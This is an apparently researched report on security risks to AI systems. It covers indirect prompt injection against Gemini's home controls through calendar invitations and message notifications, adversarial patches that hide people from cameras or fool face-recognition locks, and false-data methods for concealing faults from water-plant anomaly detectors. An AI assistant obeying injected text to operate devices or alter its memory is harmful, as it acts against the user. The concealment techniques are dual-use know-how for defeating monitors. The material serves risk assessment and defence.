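They reasoned that an attacker would now need expert knowledge of AI (1), a cluster of graphics processors (1), inside knowledge of the defences (0) and several months of preparation (0). The window of opportunity stayed at 3 and user interaction at 2. The average is (1 + 1 + 3 + 0 + 0 + 2) / 6 = 1.17, just under 1.2, so the attack becomes "unlikely" and the risk of the window attack drops from critical to medium.

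One more point on any factor would raise the average to 1.33, making the attack "moderately likely" and the risk "high". The researchers would have added that point if they had decided, for example, that the attacker needed one server instead of a cluster, or could finish in three weeks.

The original score is also at the edge of its band, because 15 points is the lowest total that counts as "very likely".

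| Total points | Average | Likelihood | Risk of the window attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 (before defences) | 2.50 | Very likely | Critical |
| 14 | 2.33 | Likely | Very high |
| 8 | 1.33 | Moderately likely | High |
| 7 (with defences) | 1.17 | Unlikely | Medium |

Both totals happen to fall where they make the improvement look largest. If the total were one point lower before the defences and one point higher after them, the risk would fall by one step, from very high to high, instead of three. An owner might accept a medium risk but refuse a high one, so the decision could depend on a one-point difference that the method can't really measure.

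The rest of the list has the same problem, because Nassi and colleagues gave all five classes of attack the same six scores after defences. If one of those scores were a point higher for every class, 13 of the 14 risks would move up a level and six would again be high. An assessor could guard against this by publishing the totals and recalculating the result with each factor one point higher and one point lower.

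The new scores are open to doubt. The researchers did not test any attack against the five defences. They applied the same reduction to misuse of a single agent's tools as to the home-control attack, although they list only chaining prevention against the former and all five defences against the latter. One of the defences, context isolation, was already largely present in Gemini, and the attack had succeeded through the output that the agents were still allowed to share.

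Preparation time also seems to mean different things in the two assessments. The score of 3 before defences fits an attacker who already has a working text and only has to send it, while the score of 0 after defences fits someone who has to discover a new attack. Once somebody has published or sold a working method, the next attacker needs very little time. Scoring reuse before defences and discovery after them may therefore make the defences look more effective than they are.

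The study also aimed to refute the belief that attacking products like Gemini requires expert knowledge, costly processors and inside access. Its residual scores are based on the assumption that an attacker would need all three once the defences were in place.

### A second way into the home controls

The team reported its findings to Google on 22 February 2025, and Google asked for 90 days to develop defences. The public demonstration followed at Black Hat in early August. Android Authority's *Poisoned calendar invite shows just how easily Gemini can be tricked* (2025) covered it on 6 August. By then, Google had announced that it had fixed the specific flaws. On 17 August, SafeBreach reported to Google that Yair had found a way round the new defences.

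This time the hostile text arrived in a message notification from an app such as WhatsApp, Slack or SMS, and the target was Gemini's voice assistant on Android. Google's changes blocked every attempt to reuse the old delaying technique. The new method caused an error in the check that matched a user's reply to a requested action, so the system recorded consent the user had never knowingly given. Yair could then operate connected windows, a boiler and lights again.

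He also saved false information in Gemini's long-term memory and scheduled an action to repeat every day, both of which had failed in the earlier study. The memory belongs to the user's account, so a message received on a phone could affect what Gemini did on a tablet or smart speaker.

Yair worked out how the check behaved by trial and error, without access to Google's code. SafeBreach does not mention a cluster of processors or state how long the work took. The attack can still be scored cautiously on the first study's scale: 3 for equipment, 1 for expertise (treating Yair as an expert), 3 for opportunity, 2 for knowledge, 0 for preparation time and 2 for user interaction. The total is 11 and the average is 1.83, which counts as "likely", and with a critical impact the risk is very high. If user interaction is lowered to 1, the average is 1.67 and the risk is still high. Under the residual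 scores, the risk was medium.

This comparison does not quite amount to a failed forecast, because Google had not adopted exactly the defences that the researchers scored. Google's *Mitigating prompt injection attacks with a layered defense strategy* (2025) lists five measures:

- classifiers, which are machine-learning models that look for malicious instructions in emails and files
- reminders to the model, placed around outside content, to keep to the user's task
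- the removal of suspicious links and of images hosted elsewhere
- requests for the user's confirmation before certain risky actions
- notices telling users about attacks that Google has blocked

Both Google's list and the one from Nassi and colleagues include user confirmation, and SafeBreach found that Google had also blocked tool chaining. But Google's list omits the A/B comparison and relies on classifiers where Nassi and colleagues had recommended fixed rules, which they considered harder to fool. All five recommended measures together might have stopped the second attack. A single successful attack also doesn't prove the "unlikely" label wrong, because unlikely attacks can still happen.

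The follow-up, however, weakens the reasoning behind the label. The researchers had assumed that anyone who got past a strong set of defences would need inside knowledge and special equipment. One experienced person did it without inside knowledge and, as far as SafeBreach reports, without special equipment. This may be partly because the residual scores measured only how hard it would be to break through the defences on known routes. Notifications were a new route, and a score for calendar invitations is of little use for judging the risk from the next kind of text an assistant is able to read.

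Google confirmed on 14 November 2025 that an improved classifier stopped the attacks, and SafeBreach published the work on 3 June 2026. The Hacker News reported that the fix was on Google's servers, so users had no update to install, and that there was no evidence that anyone had used the technique in a real attack. Users can block this route completely by disconnecting the feature that lets Gemini read notifications.

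### Google's position

Google accepted the first study's findings. In its reply, printed with the paper, it says it strengthened user confirmations for device control and other sensitive operations, improved its handling of links and deployed classifiers to detect injected instructions. It says it then reran the original attacks with many variations and found that the defences worked, but it gives no figures. The shorter version of the reply calls the techniques "theoretical", although the researchers had filmed them.

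Google does not expect to eliminate prompt injection. Andy Wen, a security director for Google Workspace, told Wired in 2025 that it would be around for a while and that real attacks were extremely rare, according to Engadget's *Researchers hacked Google Gemini to take control of a smart home*. Gavish (2026) writes in *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* that a company cannot "solve" the problem and move on.

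Gavish, who works on Google's generative AI security team, says that staff now respond to each new attack by reproducing it, generating many variants, and using these to retrain the classifiers and Gemini itself. They can also change fixed rules, including those for confirmation, links and the chaining of tools, which takes less time than retraining. He reports that attacks succeed less often as a result but doesn't say how often they still succeed, so outsiders cannot replace the assumed residual scores with measured ones.

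SafeBreach doubts that this kind of repair will be enough. It argues that as long as one model receives both the system's instructions and outside text, an attacker only has to look legitimate enough to pass. Events so far give that view some support. Google stopped one route and Yair found another. In January 2026, SiliconANGLE's *Indirect prompt injection in Google Gemini enabled unauthorized access to meeting data* (2026) described yet another, which Google had already closed. In that attack, which did not involve the home, the security company Miggo hid instructions in the description field of a calendar invitation and used them to access private meeting data.

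### Gemini for Home and Alexa+

Google has since put Gemini on its smart speakers, under the name Gemini for Home. It combines the two abilities that the 2025 attack exploited. Google advertises that the assistant will read the user's schedule aloud, and *100 things to try with the new Gemini for Home voice assistant* includes commands to set the temperature, show a camera's picture and lock all the doors. Locking a door is safer than unlocking it, so a manufacturer could allow locking by voice but refuse unlocking. The impact of an injected command depends heavily on such choices.

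Amazon's rebuilt assistant, Alexa+, is also gaining access to more outside services. iClarified's *Amazon Unveils AI-Powered Smart Home Toolkit, MCP Integrations for Alexa+* (2026) reports that developers can now connect their own services to it through the Model Context Protocol, a standard way of linking language models to tools and data, and that customers can pay by voice. Each connected service could give the assistant text written by someone other than the user.

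As of early December 2026, no researcher appears to have published an indirect prompt injection attack on Gemini for Home or Alexa+. BGR's *Can Your Amazon Alexa Devices Be Hacked?* describes only older attacks on Alexa that used other methods, including a 2018 attack that required physical access to the device and a 2019 attack in which a malicious add-on asked users for their passwords.

The lack of published attacks is weak evidence that the two products are safe, since researchers keep finding the same weakness in related ones. Notebookcheck's *Claude, Gemini, Comet* reports that at Black Hat in 2026, the security company Zenity Labs made five AI browsers, including Gemini in Chrome, act against their users with an email, a calendar invitation or a link. But before applying the 2025 scores to a new speaker, an assessor would have to establish whether it reads text from strangers, which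 devices it can operate, and whether it requires confirmation before it acts.

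## Cameras and face-recognition locks fooled by printed patterns

A printed pattern called an adversarial patch can make a camera's model overlook a person or mistake one face for another. This is a physical evasion attack. Someone has to carry the patch into view, whereas an attacker can send a hostile calendar invitation from another country. The patch also has to keep working as the person carrying it walks, turns and passes through shade.

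### Making a patch

Many security cameras run an object detector, a model that draws boxes around things in an image and scores how likely each box is to contain a given type of object, such as a person. If every score for a person is below a threshold, often about 0.5, the detector does not report a person.

Bagley, Meakin and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters*, describe the usual way to make a patch. A program starts with random noise, varies its angle, size, brightness and contrast, and pastes it onto photographs of people. It runs the detector on the results and adjusts the pattern slightly to lower the scores. Over many rounds, it searches for the pattern p that will

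minimise E[ maxᵢ sᵢ(x ⊕ t(p)) ] + α·TV(p).

Here x is a photograph, t is one random variation, and x ⊕ t(p) is the photograph with the varied pattern pasted in. The detector checks many regions of each image, and sᵢ is its score for region i. The formula takes the highest score because one high score is enough to reveal the person. E is the average over all photographs and variations. Without this averaging, the program might find a pattern that worked in one picture but failed as soon as the wearer moved.

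Total variation (TV) adds up the colour differences between neighbouring pixels. This term favours smoother patterns, because printers reproduce fine speckle badly and distant cameras blur it. Bagley and colleagues set its weight, α, to 2.5.

The program needs full access to a detector to work out each adjustment, but the attacker can use a freely available detector as a substitute for the one in the camera.

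### Hiding a person from a detector

*PBCAT* (2025) credits Thys and colleagues with the first printed patches that fooled person detectors, in 2019. A person held a piece of printed cardboard in front of their body to evade YOLOv2, an early member of a family of fast detectors now common in video surveillance.

The 2019 method still works fairly well on newer detectors, at least in digital tests. Yan, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models*, compared it with their own patch, which also shifts the detector's boxes and disrupts the step that merges overlapping ones. They measured average precision, which combines how many people a detector finds with how many of its boxes are correct, and set it at 100 per cent for photographs without a patch. YOLOv9's score fell to 16 per cent with the older method and 7 per cent with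 the new one. Faster R-CNN, which has a different design, fell to 39 per cent with the older method and 28 per cent with the new one.

Those figures are for patches tested on the same detector used to make them. When Yan and colleagues tested a patch on a different detector, the score on the same photographs ranged from 44 per cent to almost zero. An attacker who doesn't know which detector a camera uses could therefore do very well or rather badly.

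The physical test was much narrower. Volunteers wore a printed patch 24 cm square at 0.5, 1 and 1.5 metres from the camera and at three angles, with 20 trials per combination, 180 in all. Yan and colleagues report high success rates, with the best results at 1 to 1.5 metres. They treat 1.5 metres as the far range for surveillance, but a camera above a driveway has to detect people several times further away.

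Adversarial patches become less effective with distance. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (2025) used 540 frames taken with an iPhone 16 Pro and found that the detector's average precision rose from 60 per cent at close range to 85 per cent at 9 metres. Brighter light also made the attack less effective. A burglar wearing a patch and crossing a lit garden towards the camera would thus be easiest to detect at the start, when the household still had time to react.

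A flat patch also disappears from view when its wearer turns around, so some researchers make clothes from cloth printed with a repeating pattern, as *A Single Set of Adversarial Clothes Breaks Multiple Defense Methods* (2025) describes. One set of these clothes defeated several defences in physical tests.

Physical results are hard to compare across papers because a volunteer's posture or a crease in the printout can change the outcome. Bagley and colleagues complain that most papers offer only a few real-world demonstrations. They replaced volunteers with life-size cardboard figures and showed each patch on a screen, so that every patch was tested in the same pose and position. *AdvScene* (2026) also concludes that evaluation has lagged behind the design of attacks.

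### Avoiding recognition and passing as someone else

A face-recognition model converts a face into a list of numbers. The lock compares this list with the one it stored when the owner enrolled, and opens if the two are similar enough. An attacker can try to lower the match with their own stored face (dodging) or raise the match with someone else's (impersonation). As with a detector, a program adjusts the pattern, but here it does so to change the similarity score.

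Only impersonation can open a face-recognition lock. Dodging leaves the door locked, so it doesn't help a burglar, though it could help someone avoid a camera that looks for known faces. Several of the most recent physical tests, including the next two, measured only dodging, so they are not evidence that a printed pattern can open a lock.

In *Real-World Transferable Adversarial Attack on Face-Recognition Systems* (2025), Kaznacheev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues printed a grey pattern to be worn on the forehead. Ten people wore it in 60-second videos as they walked towards the camera, indoors and outdoors. ArcFace, the model used to make the pattern, misidentified them in 63 to 72 per cent of frames. FaceNet, which was not used to make it, misidentified them in 92 to 99 per cent.

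Much of the FaceNet result may come simply from covering the forehead, since it would be surprising if a patch were better at fooling a model that its makers had never used. FaceNet seems to depend heavily on the forehead. In digital tests, pasting a stranger's forehead onto the face defeated it 64 to 68 per cent of the time, against about 6 per cent for ArcFace. The rates also apply to single frames, and a camera that recognised someone in a third of the frames of a one-minute video would have many chances to identify them.

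Making the pattern took about 10,000 similarity scores. Kaznacheev and colleagues report that the free tier of Microsoft's Azure Face service allows 20 requests a minute, so getting 10,000 scores would take more than eight hours. At the default paid rate of ten requests a second, it would take 17 minutes. A door lock would be much harder to practise on, since it usually shows only whether it has opened.

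Leonenkova, Shumitskaya and colleagues (2026), in *From Pixels to Reality*, tested a commercial face-recognition camera without knowing its inner workings. Five volunteers each held a phone near their mouth, displaying a patch made for their own face. Each volunteer tried five patches five times, for a total of 125 trials per method. The best version stopped the camera from recognising them in 56 per cent of trials, compared with 24 to 28 per cent for three older attacks. A blank screen or a random pattern had no such effect, so the phone covering part of the face does not explain the result.

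*Adversarial Patch Attacks on Deep-Learning-Based Face Recognition Systems Using Generative Adversarial Networks*, published in 2023, tested a patch on a pair of glasses. In physical tests, the attack succeeded 64 per cent of the time for impersonation and 82 per cent for dodging. Surprisingly, both rates were higher than in the digital tests, which gave 47 and 58 per cent. Success also depended on how many people were in the face database. Because such rates depend on the test set-up as much as on the attack, an average across papers would be difficult to interpret.

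### Do the usual measures reflect real security?

Research on adversarial attacks tends to focus on changes that people can't see. In *Rethinking the Threat and Accessibility of Adversarial Attacks against Face Recognition Systems*, Cao, Zhu and colleagues (2024) questioned whether invisibility has much to do with the danger to real products. For their own, conspicuous attack, they showed the camera a printed photograph of a face under coloured light. It fooled the model that checks for fakes more than 96 per cent of the time and the whole recognition system 88 per cent of the time. People they surveyed rated visible but easy attacks as the more serious danger, and these judgements differed from the machine-measured scores.

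Usually nobody is watching a front-door lock late at night, so a burglar gains little from a pattern too subtle for people to notice. The cost of the attack and the number of tries the lock allows are more important. At a staffed reception desk, a photograph used to fool the camera would probably attract attention.

Hamon and Junklewitz, of the European Commission's research centre, make a similar argument about patches on traffic signs in *Exploring the Feasibility of Physical Adversarial Attacks*. Besides success rates, they want risk assessors to consider whether someone else can reproduce the attack from the published description or code, and whether an attacker could carry it out in real conditions. Published code is often too unfinished for others to use. This makes an attack less likely for now, but perhaps not for long, since one competent programmer could repair the code and share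 it.

Reported success rates also depend on how a study defines success. *Attacking CNN-based anti-spoofing face authentication in the physical domain* (2019) counted a physical attack only if the system accepted the face as real and also recognised it as the victim's. This is the right test for a lock, because a study that attacks the recognition model alone may report a high success rate for an attack that a simple check for photographs would stop.

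### What liveness checks and depth sensing add

A liveness check tests whether a living person is in front of the camera. It may check for blinking, paper texture or screen glare. Depth sensing measures the distance to many points on the face, often by projecting a pattern of infrared dots, and can reject a photograph because it is flat.

Trend Micro's *No Entry* reports that certain access-control devices accept a still picture on a phone, so an intruder can fool them without an adversarial patch. It adds that an intruder can often find a clear photograph of an employee on social media.

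An attacker who wears patterned glasses still has a live face with a normal three-dimensional shape, so both checks correctly let the attacker through to the recognition step. Depth sensing helps there only if the lock also compares the shape of the face with the owner's. An assessor should therefore ask whether a lock uses depth to detect fakes, to identify the owner, or both.

Many access-control systems use infrared cameras, which offer some protection against a picture shown on a phone, because the screen gives off little infrared light and appears dark in the image. However, Cohen and Sharif (2023) questioned the belief that near-infrared face recognition is more secure because its images vary less. They designed a wearable accessory to mislead it and tested the attack against six models, some with defences.

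An attacker can target the depth check directly by wearing a mask. *Towards Effective Adversarial Textured 3D Meshes on Physical Face Recognition* (2023) describes adversarial 3D face shapes that can be printed and worn. The researchers tested them on four commercial anti-spoofing services, two phones and two access-control systems, and found weaknesses in several of them. An attacker would need to make a mask for each victim, which takes considerably more effort than printing a photograph.

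An attacker can also put the pattern directly on the face. *Adversarial Camouflage* (2026) describes ProjAttacker, which uses light to project an adversarial mask onto the face, and reports that make-up attacks have proved hard to transfer to the real world. Projected light does not change the shape of the face, so a depth check that only rejects flat pictures would not stop this attack.

Manufacturers can test these checks under ISO/IEC 30107, the international standard for "presentation attacks". These attacks include printouts, replayed videos, masks and accessories such as adversarial glasses, according to *Intentional Electromagnetic Interference Attacks on Facial Recognition* (2026). The part of the standard on testing calls for a separate error rate for each type of attack. A buyer should check which types the manufacturer tested, because a lock that rejected every photograph in the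 laboratory may never have been tested with patterned glasses.

### A missed intruder and a missed worker

If a camera above a back door uses the same detector as a camera that stops a factory vehicle when a person is in its way, a patch that hides people from the door camera will probably hide them from the factory camera too. The two risks otherwise have little in common.

A burglar who uses a printed patch to avoid triggering a home camera's alert may need it to work in every frame the camera analyses between the garden gate and the door. If the patch hid the burglar in 90 per cent of frames and each frame were independent, the chance of getting through ten frames undetected would be 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 per cent. The true figure could be higher, because a patch that works in one frame will often work in the next. Even so, a burglar may find it easier to cover the lens, jam the Wi-Fi or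 choose another house.

If the attack works, a motion sensor, a contact switch on the door or a neighbour may still reveal the burglar. The camera may also keep a recording, unless it records only when it detects a person. The household would most likely lose property, which it can insure, but a burglar who surprises someone at home may hurt them.

In a factory, a short gap in detection is enough to cause harm. The closest experiment to this used a car. *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection* (2025) describes a test in which a pedestrian wore an A4 patch on their chest and was filmed from an approaching car. From 4 metres away until contact, the detector, YOLOv4-tiny, missed the person for more than two continuous seconds. It reliably detected the same person when they held a blank sheet. Covering 4 metres in more than two seconds means an average speed below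 7.2 km/h, which many factory vehicles can reach. A vehicle that also used detections from a few seconds earlier might still have stopped.

It is harder to say who would carry out this attack. The person wearing the patch gets hurt, so a saboteur would have to put the pattern on someone else's clothing. Workers might also wear one deliberately if the camera kept stopping the machine for no reason. Xu and Li warn that a system that rejects too many normal inputs can interrupt production. People under pressure to meet a target sometimes defeat safeguards, though they could usually do so more easily by putting tape over the lens.

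Ordinary errors are probably a greater danger than patches in most factories, since a detector may miss a worker who is crouching or half hidden behind a pallet. A defence against patches can add to these errors. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* found that one method, PAD, tended to mistake people for patches, which led the detector to make wrong predictions. Two other methods, LGS and NAPGuard, removed the printed patch.

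A factory can't rely on someone watching a screen to stop a machine within two seconds. A fence with an interlocked gate can keep people out, and a light curtain stops the machine when anything breaks its beams, whatever the person is wearing. A missed detection may cause no harm if such a safeguard is in place, but otherwise a worker could lose a hand or die. An assessor of the home camera should therefore concentrate on how likely a burglar is to try a patch, while an assessor of the factory camera should first establish whether it is the only protection.

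The general machine-safety standards make that arrangement difficult to justify for an AI camera. ISO 13849-1 rates a safety function by its probability of dangerous failure per hour. Performance level d, a common requirement for industrial robots, allows less than one in a million. Engineers can estimate this probability for a relay from records of random faults. A learned detector fails on particular inputs, which an attacker can supply on purpose, so engineers can't derive the hourly probability from a clean test record or a patch's success rate. ISO/IEC TR 5469, a 2024 technical report on AI and functional safety, offers guidance on the problem but sets no requirements for certifying a camera. Unless a manufacturer can show certification that covers the detection of people itself, a plant should use the camera only in addition to a light curtain or fence.

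## Hiding faults from the models that monitor water plants and machines

A burst pipe or worn bearing usually changes a plant's sensor readings before anyone sees the damage, and many operators use a machine-learning model to check those readings. An attacker can hide the fault by feeding the model false readings, which is called false data injection. Unlike wearing a printed patch, this normally requires first breaking into the plant's network or tampering with its sensors.

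Plants use anomaly detectors to raise alarms about current problems, so hiding a fault from one can matter within minutes. They also use prognostic models to estimate how long a machine will last. A wrong estimate does harm slowly because workers miss maintenance the machine needs.

### How a detector learns what is normal

Plants have long records of normal running and very few records of attacks, since collecting more could damage the equipment. Engineers therefore often train a detector on normal readings alone. A common choice is an autoencoder, a neural network that learns to reproduce its own input. Because the training covers only normal readings, the network reproduces those well and abnormal ones badly. If xᵢ is the reading from sensor i and x̂ᵢ is the network's reconstruction of it, the error over n sensors is

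error = (1/n) · Σ (xᵢ − x̂ᵢ)².

The detector raises an alarm when this error exceeds a threshold, θ (theta).

Suppose a pumping station has three sensors, for pump speed, flow and pressure, each scaled from 0 to 1, and their readings rise and fall together in normal running. A very simple autoencoder could then reduce the three readings to their average and return that average for each sensor. Let θ be 0.002. The figures below are invented.

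| Situation | Speed | Flow | Pressure | Reconstruction | Error | Alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal running | 0.60 | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.0003 | No |
| Burst pipe | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.060 | Yes |
| Burst, with last night's pressure replayed | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.57 | 0.082 | Yes |
| Burst, with the best possible false pressure | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.015 | Yes |
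| Burst, with flow and pressure both falsified | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0 | No |

An attacker who controls only the pressure reading can't hide this burst at all. Replaying a normal reading from the night before makes the error larger, because that pressure doesn't match the current pump speed and flow. Controlling two of the three readings is enough to hide the burst completely.

The threshold θ determines how many false alarms the operators get. *Constrained Concealment Attacks against Reconstruction-based Anomaly Detectors in Industrial Control Systems* (Erba, Taormina and colleagues, 2019) describes attacks on a detector whose designers had set θ at the 99.5th percentile of the errors on the training data. One normal reading in 200 would exceed θ, or 432 a day in a plant sampled every second. To reduce false alarms, the designers averaged the error over a period, such as a minute,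 before comparing it with θ, but this also delays real alarms.

A change in how a plant runs can also look like a fault. *Product-Aware Deep Autoencoders for Robust Process Monitoring in Multi-Product Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) describes how monitoring models that assume a single way of operating become much less accurate when a chemical plant switches between products. Operators who get an alarm at every switch may raise the threshold, which makes it easier for an attacker to hide a fault.

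### SWaT, WADI and BATADAL

Much of the research on industrial detectors uses the same few water systems. One is Secure Water Treatment (SWaT), a small working plant at the Singapore University of Technology and Design that produces five gallons of treated water a minute. It has six stages, including chemical dosing, ultrafiltration and reverse osmosis, with 51 sensors and actuators. *Adversarial Sample Generation for Anomaly Detection in Industrial Control Systems* (Mustafa, Khan and colleagues, 2025) describes the public dataset, which covers seven days of normal operation and four days in which researchers carried out 36 attacks. Some attacks aimed to overflow or empty tanks, and others to break pipes or stop the filtration.

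Water Distribution (WADI), at the same university, is a physical model of a supply network, with reservoir tanks, consumer tanks, booster pumps and three controllers. Erba and colleagues used readings from 82 of its sensors, taken every second over 14 normal days and two days that included 15 attacks.

BATADAL began as a competition between attack-detection programs. Its organisers simulated a water distribution network with 43 readings, covering a year of normal operation and 14 attacks. Erba and colleagues recreated the attacks because the original data already contained readings that the organisers had concealed by hand.

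Accuracy is a poor measure on such data. Of the 449,919 rows in SWaT's attack recording, 396,019 are normal, so a detector that never raised an alarm would be 88 per cent accurate. Mustafa and colleagues report 95 per cent accuracy for classifiers they trained on normal data and 112,480 altered attack samples. They made those samples from the attack recording they later used for testing, so the result is weak evidence of how the classifiers would handle a new kind of attack. Papers also differ on the size of the normal data, as Mustafa and colleagues used 410,400 rows, while *SRLR* (2025) gives 495,000.

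### Concealing an attack from the detector

Erba and colleagues assumed that an intruder was already manipulating the plant and wanted to hide the effects. Controllers send their readings to a supervisory computer, which runs the detector, and the intruder alters some of the readings on the way. The controllers still receive the true values.

They considered intruders with different amounts of access. The strongest could read and alter everything. A weaker one could read everything but alter only the readings from one controller, such as the one at a remote pumping station. The weakest could neither read nor alter anything beyond that one controller. For each intruder, they compared up to three methods:

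- In a replay attack, the intruder records normal readings and plays them back later, at the same time of day.
- In the iterative attack, the intruder has a full copy of the detector. A program finds the reading with the largest error, tries other values within its normal range, and repeats this until the total error falls below θ or the program reaches a limit. This is a white-box attack.
- In the learning-based attack, the intruder knows only that the plant uses a detector of this general type. The intruder trains a separate autoencoder on intercepted normal readings, then passes the abnormal readings through it to make them look normal.

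They measured recall, the share of time steps during an attack that the detector correctly flags. An intruder wants it to be zero.

| Readings the intruder can alter | Method | Recall, BATADAL | Recall, WADI |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (no concealment) | – | 0.60 | 0.68 |
| All | Replay | 0 | 0.07 |
| All | Iterative | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| All | Learning-based | 0.14 | 0.31 |
| One controller's | Replay | 0.36 | 0.64 |
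| One controller's | Iterative | 0.34 | 0.12 |
| One controller's | Learning-based | 0.34 | 0.36 |
| One controller's, with no view of the rest | Learning-based | 0.39 | 0.45 |

The detector missed at least a third of the attack time even without any concealment. An intruder with full control needed no machine learning, because simple replay worked at least as well as either of the other methods. With less control, knowing the detector helped greatly on WADI, where altering only 4 of the 82 readings lowered recall from 0.68 to 0.12. This is probably partly because the error formula averages over all 82 sensors, so correcting the few worst readings can bring the average below the threshold.

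The learning-based attack needed little training data. On WADI, an autoencoder trained on 16 hours of normal readings reduced the detector's recall to 0.24, compared with 0.31 when it was trained on all the data. The difference suggests that results vary somewhat between training runs. The attack also worked against two other neural-network detector designs on BATADAL.

Recall per time step doesn't show how many attacks went unnoticed. BATADAL samples every 15 minutes, so a 50-hour attack covers 200 readings. At a recall of 0.14, the detector would flag about 28 of them, and an operator needs only one alarm to start investigating. But that recall is an average, so the detector could have flagged some attacks repeatedly and missed others entirely.

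Erba and colleagues then tested the detector on the live WADI plant. During seven hours of normal running, it raised two ten-minute false alarms, a rate of about seven a day. When they tampered with the plant's actuators in five ways, the detector caught four. When either the iterative or the learning-based method was used to disguise the readings, it caught none. The researchers simulated the replacement of the readings instead of intercepting them on the network. The test shows that the calculations are fast enough for a live plant, with the learning-based method taking about 5 milliseconds per set of readings, but it doesn't show how easily an intruder could gain the access needed to replace readings.

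### Readings that have to agree with one another

A false reading has to fit the readings that the intruder can't change. In a tank, this follows from the conservation of water. *BALLAST* (2026) describes a defence that continuously calculates

r = | dV/dt − inflow + outflow |,

where V is the volume of water in the tank and dV/dt is how fast it is changing. If the readings are correct, r stays close to zero. The tank in that study normally receives 2.5 cubic metres an hour and loses 1.8, so it should gain 0.7. An intruder who hides the rising water by holding the level reading steady makes r equal to 0.7. To bring it back to zero, the intruder must also falsify a flow reading, which then has to fit the position of the valve and the speed of the pump.

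This explains why replay can backfire. On BATADAL, Erba and colleagues chose sets of sensors that favoured the attacker, yet replaying some of these sets triggered more alarms on average than no concealment. The detector's recall fell below its original level only when they replayed 40 of the 43 sensors. They conclude that replay fails when the intruder controls less than 95 per cent of the readings.

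Their other results don't support such a general rule. On WADI, replaying three or more well-chosen readings reduced recall. On BATADAL, replaying all the readings from a single controller reduced it to 0.36. A controller often handles one part of the process, so its readings may agree with one another even when they are out of date. A plant's protection therefore depends on which readings are sent together. An assessor would have to check this at each plant, because an average across sensors is little help in judging it.

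An intruder who knows how sensor readings relate to one another can falsify them while preserving those relations. According to *Out of Sync, Out of Sight* (2026), Zizzo and colleagues hid real attacks on SWaT from a detector by altering an average of 2.87 of 12 monitored sensors. *Information-Theoretic Digital Twins for Stealthy Attack Detection in Industrial Control Systems* (2026) reports that reconstruction-based detectors struggle with false readings that stay within normal statistical ranges. The water-balance check in *BALLAST* does not cover an intruder who knows the equation and changes several readings together. *Out of Sync, Out of Sight* presents an attack that leaves every value intact and changes only when the messages arrive.

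The water-balance check was more useful against data poisoning. *BALLAST* corrupted a tenth of the data used to train a digital twin, a model of the plant that approves or rejects control actions. The poisoned twin approved an unsafe action in 78.5 per cent of trials without the check and in 12.1 per cent with it. The check uses an equation from physics, so corrupting the twin's training data does not change it.

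### Experiments in which the plant responds

Most tests alter recorded data, so the plant can't react and the experimenter never has to deal with the attack's later effects. In a closed-loop experiment, each action changes the process, the controller responds, and the attacker has to conceal the result.

*Design and Detection of Covert Man-in-the-Middle Cyberattacks on Water Treatment Plants* (Mattos, Schmidt and colleagues, 2025) simulates such a loop for the fluoride dosing at a real plant in Malaysia. The intruder sits between the controller and the process, adds a dosing command, predicts its effect on the fluoride level, and subtracts the prediction from the reading. If the prediction is perfect, the controller receives a normal reading whatever the real level is.

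An imperfect prediction leaves a trace. If the intruder's model predicts α times the true effect, the false reading will be off by

(1 − α) × the true effect.

Suppose the real level rises from 0.50 to 0.60 and the intruder's model predicts only 95 per cent of the increase. The intruder subtracts 0.095 instead of 0.1, so the reading is 0.505 instead of 0.50. A detector might notice the extra 0.005 if the signal has little noise, but ordinary sensor noise could hide it. The intruder can reduce this error by studying the plant for longer or by making a smaller change.

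Mattos and colleagues ran 10,201 simulations, one for each combination of 101 sizes of change and 101 levels of model error, which went up to 10 per cent. Larger changes and larger model errors made the attack easier to detect. They compared two statistical detectors, neither of which is a neural network. PASAD, which compares the recent pattern of a signal with its earlier pattern, gave more consistent results than CUSUM, which adds up deviations over time.

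The simulation favours the defender in some ways. It has no outside disturbances and uses the same random noise in every run, and the researchers set each alarm threshold just above the highest value seen without an attack. A real plant with changing demand would probably need higher thresholds. The simulation also favours the intruder, because it has a single loop with simple dynamics and a delay that the intruder already knows.

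In *Baiting AI*, Pasikhani, Gope and colleagues (2026) built a physical liquid-mixing system with a Siemens controller and the type of industrial network found in factories. They trained an attacker to gradually wear out the actuators and spoil the product while avoiding detection. The attacker learned when and how to disturb the process through reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and error.

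The researchers tested five types of neural-network intrusion detector. A black-box attacker reduced recall by 17 to 28 per cent, a gray-box attacker by 29 to 69 per cent, and a white-box attacker by up to 99.95 per cent. An outsider's results would be closer to the black-box figures. The researchers did not test detectors based on physical relations, such as the water balance. They expect the method to work better in mixing, dosing and filtration, where small delays are easy to miss, than in tightly timed motion or safety systems.

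### A missed alarm and a damaged plant

An intruder can send a false reading to the controller or only to the supervisory computer. A false reading sent to the controller can cause damage directly. Mustafa and colleagues give the example of a level reading that is too high, which keeps a pump running until the tank is empty and the pump burns out. In the study by Erba and colleagues, the false reading goes only to the supervisory computer. The damage then comes from a separate manipulation of the plant, and the false reading delays the people who would stop it.

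The harm from fooling the detector is therefore whatever happens during the extra delay. Suppose the tank that gains 0.7 cubic metres an hour has room for another 1.4, so it will overflow in two hours. If the detector would have raised an alarm after 15 minutes, an operator would have had plenty of time to close the inlet, so hiding the attack lets the tank overflow. But if a separate float switch closes the inlet when the tank is full, the tank doesn't overflow in either case. If a pipe would burst within a few seconds, an alarm that averages readings over a minute would come too late even if the attack weren't hidden.

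Manipulating a plant doesn't always damage it. In *Attack Pattern Mining to Discover Hidden Threats to Industrial Control Systems*, Umer, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) used a program to generate more than 100,000 possible manipulations of SWaT and tried a selection on the running plant. Of the first 15 they list, three matched what the plant was already doing and one had no observed effect. The others had effects such as raising the level in a tank or adding too much of a chemical. Most of these trials lasted between two and seven minutes. In one case, the researchers write that a tank overflowed, but in their results table they record only a rising level that "could overflow the tank", which a safety assessor would treat as a different outcome.

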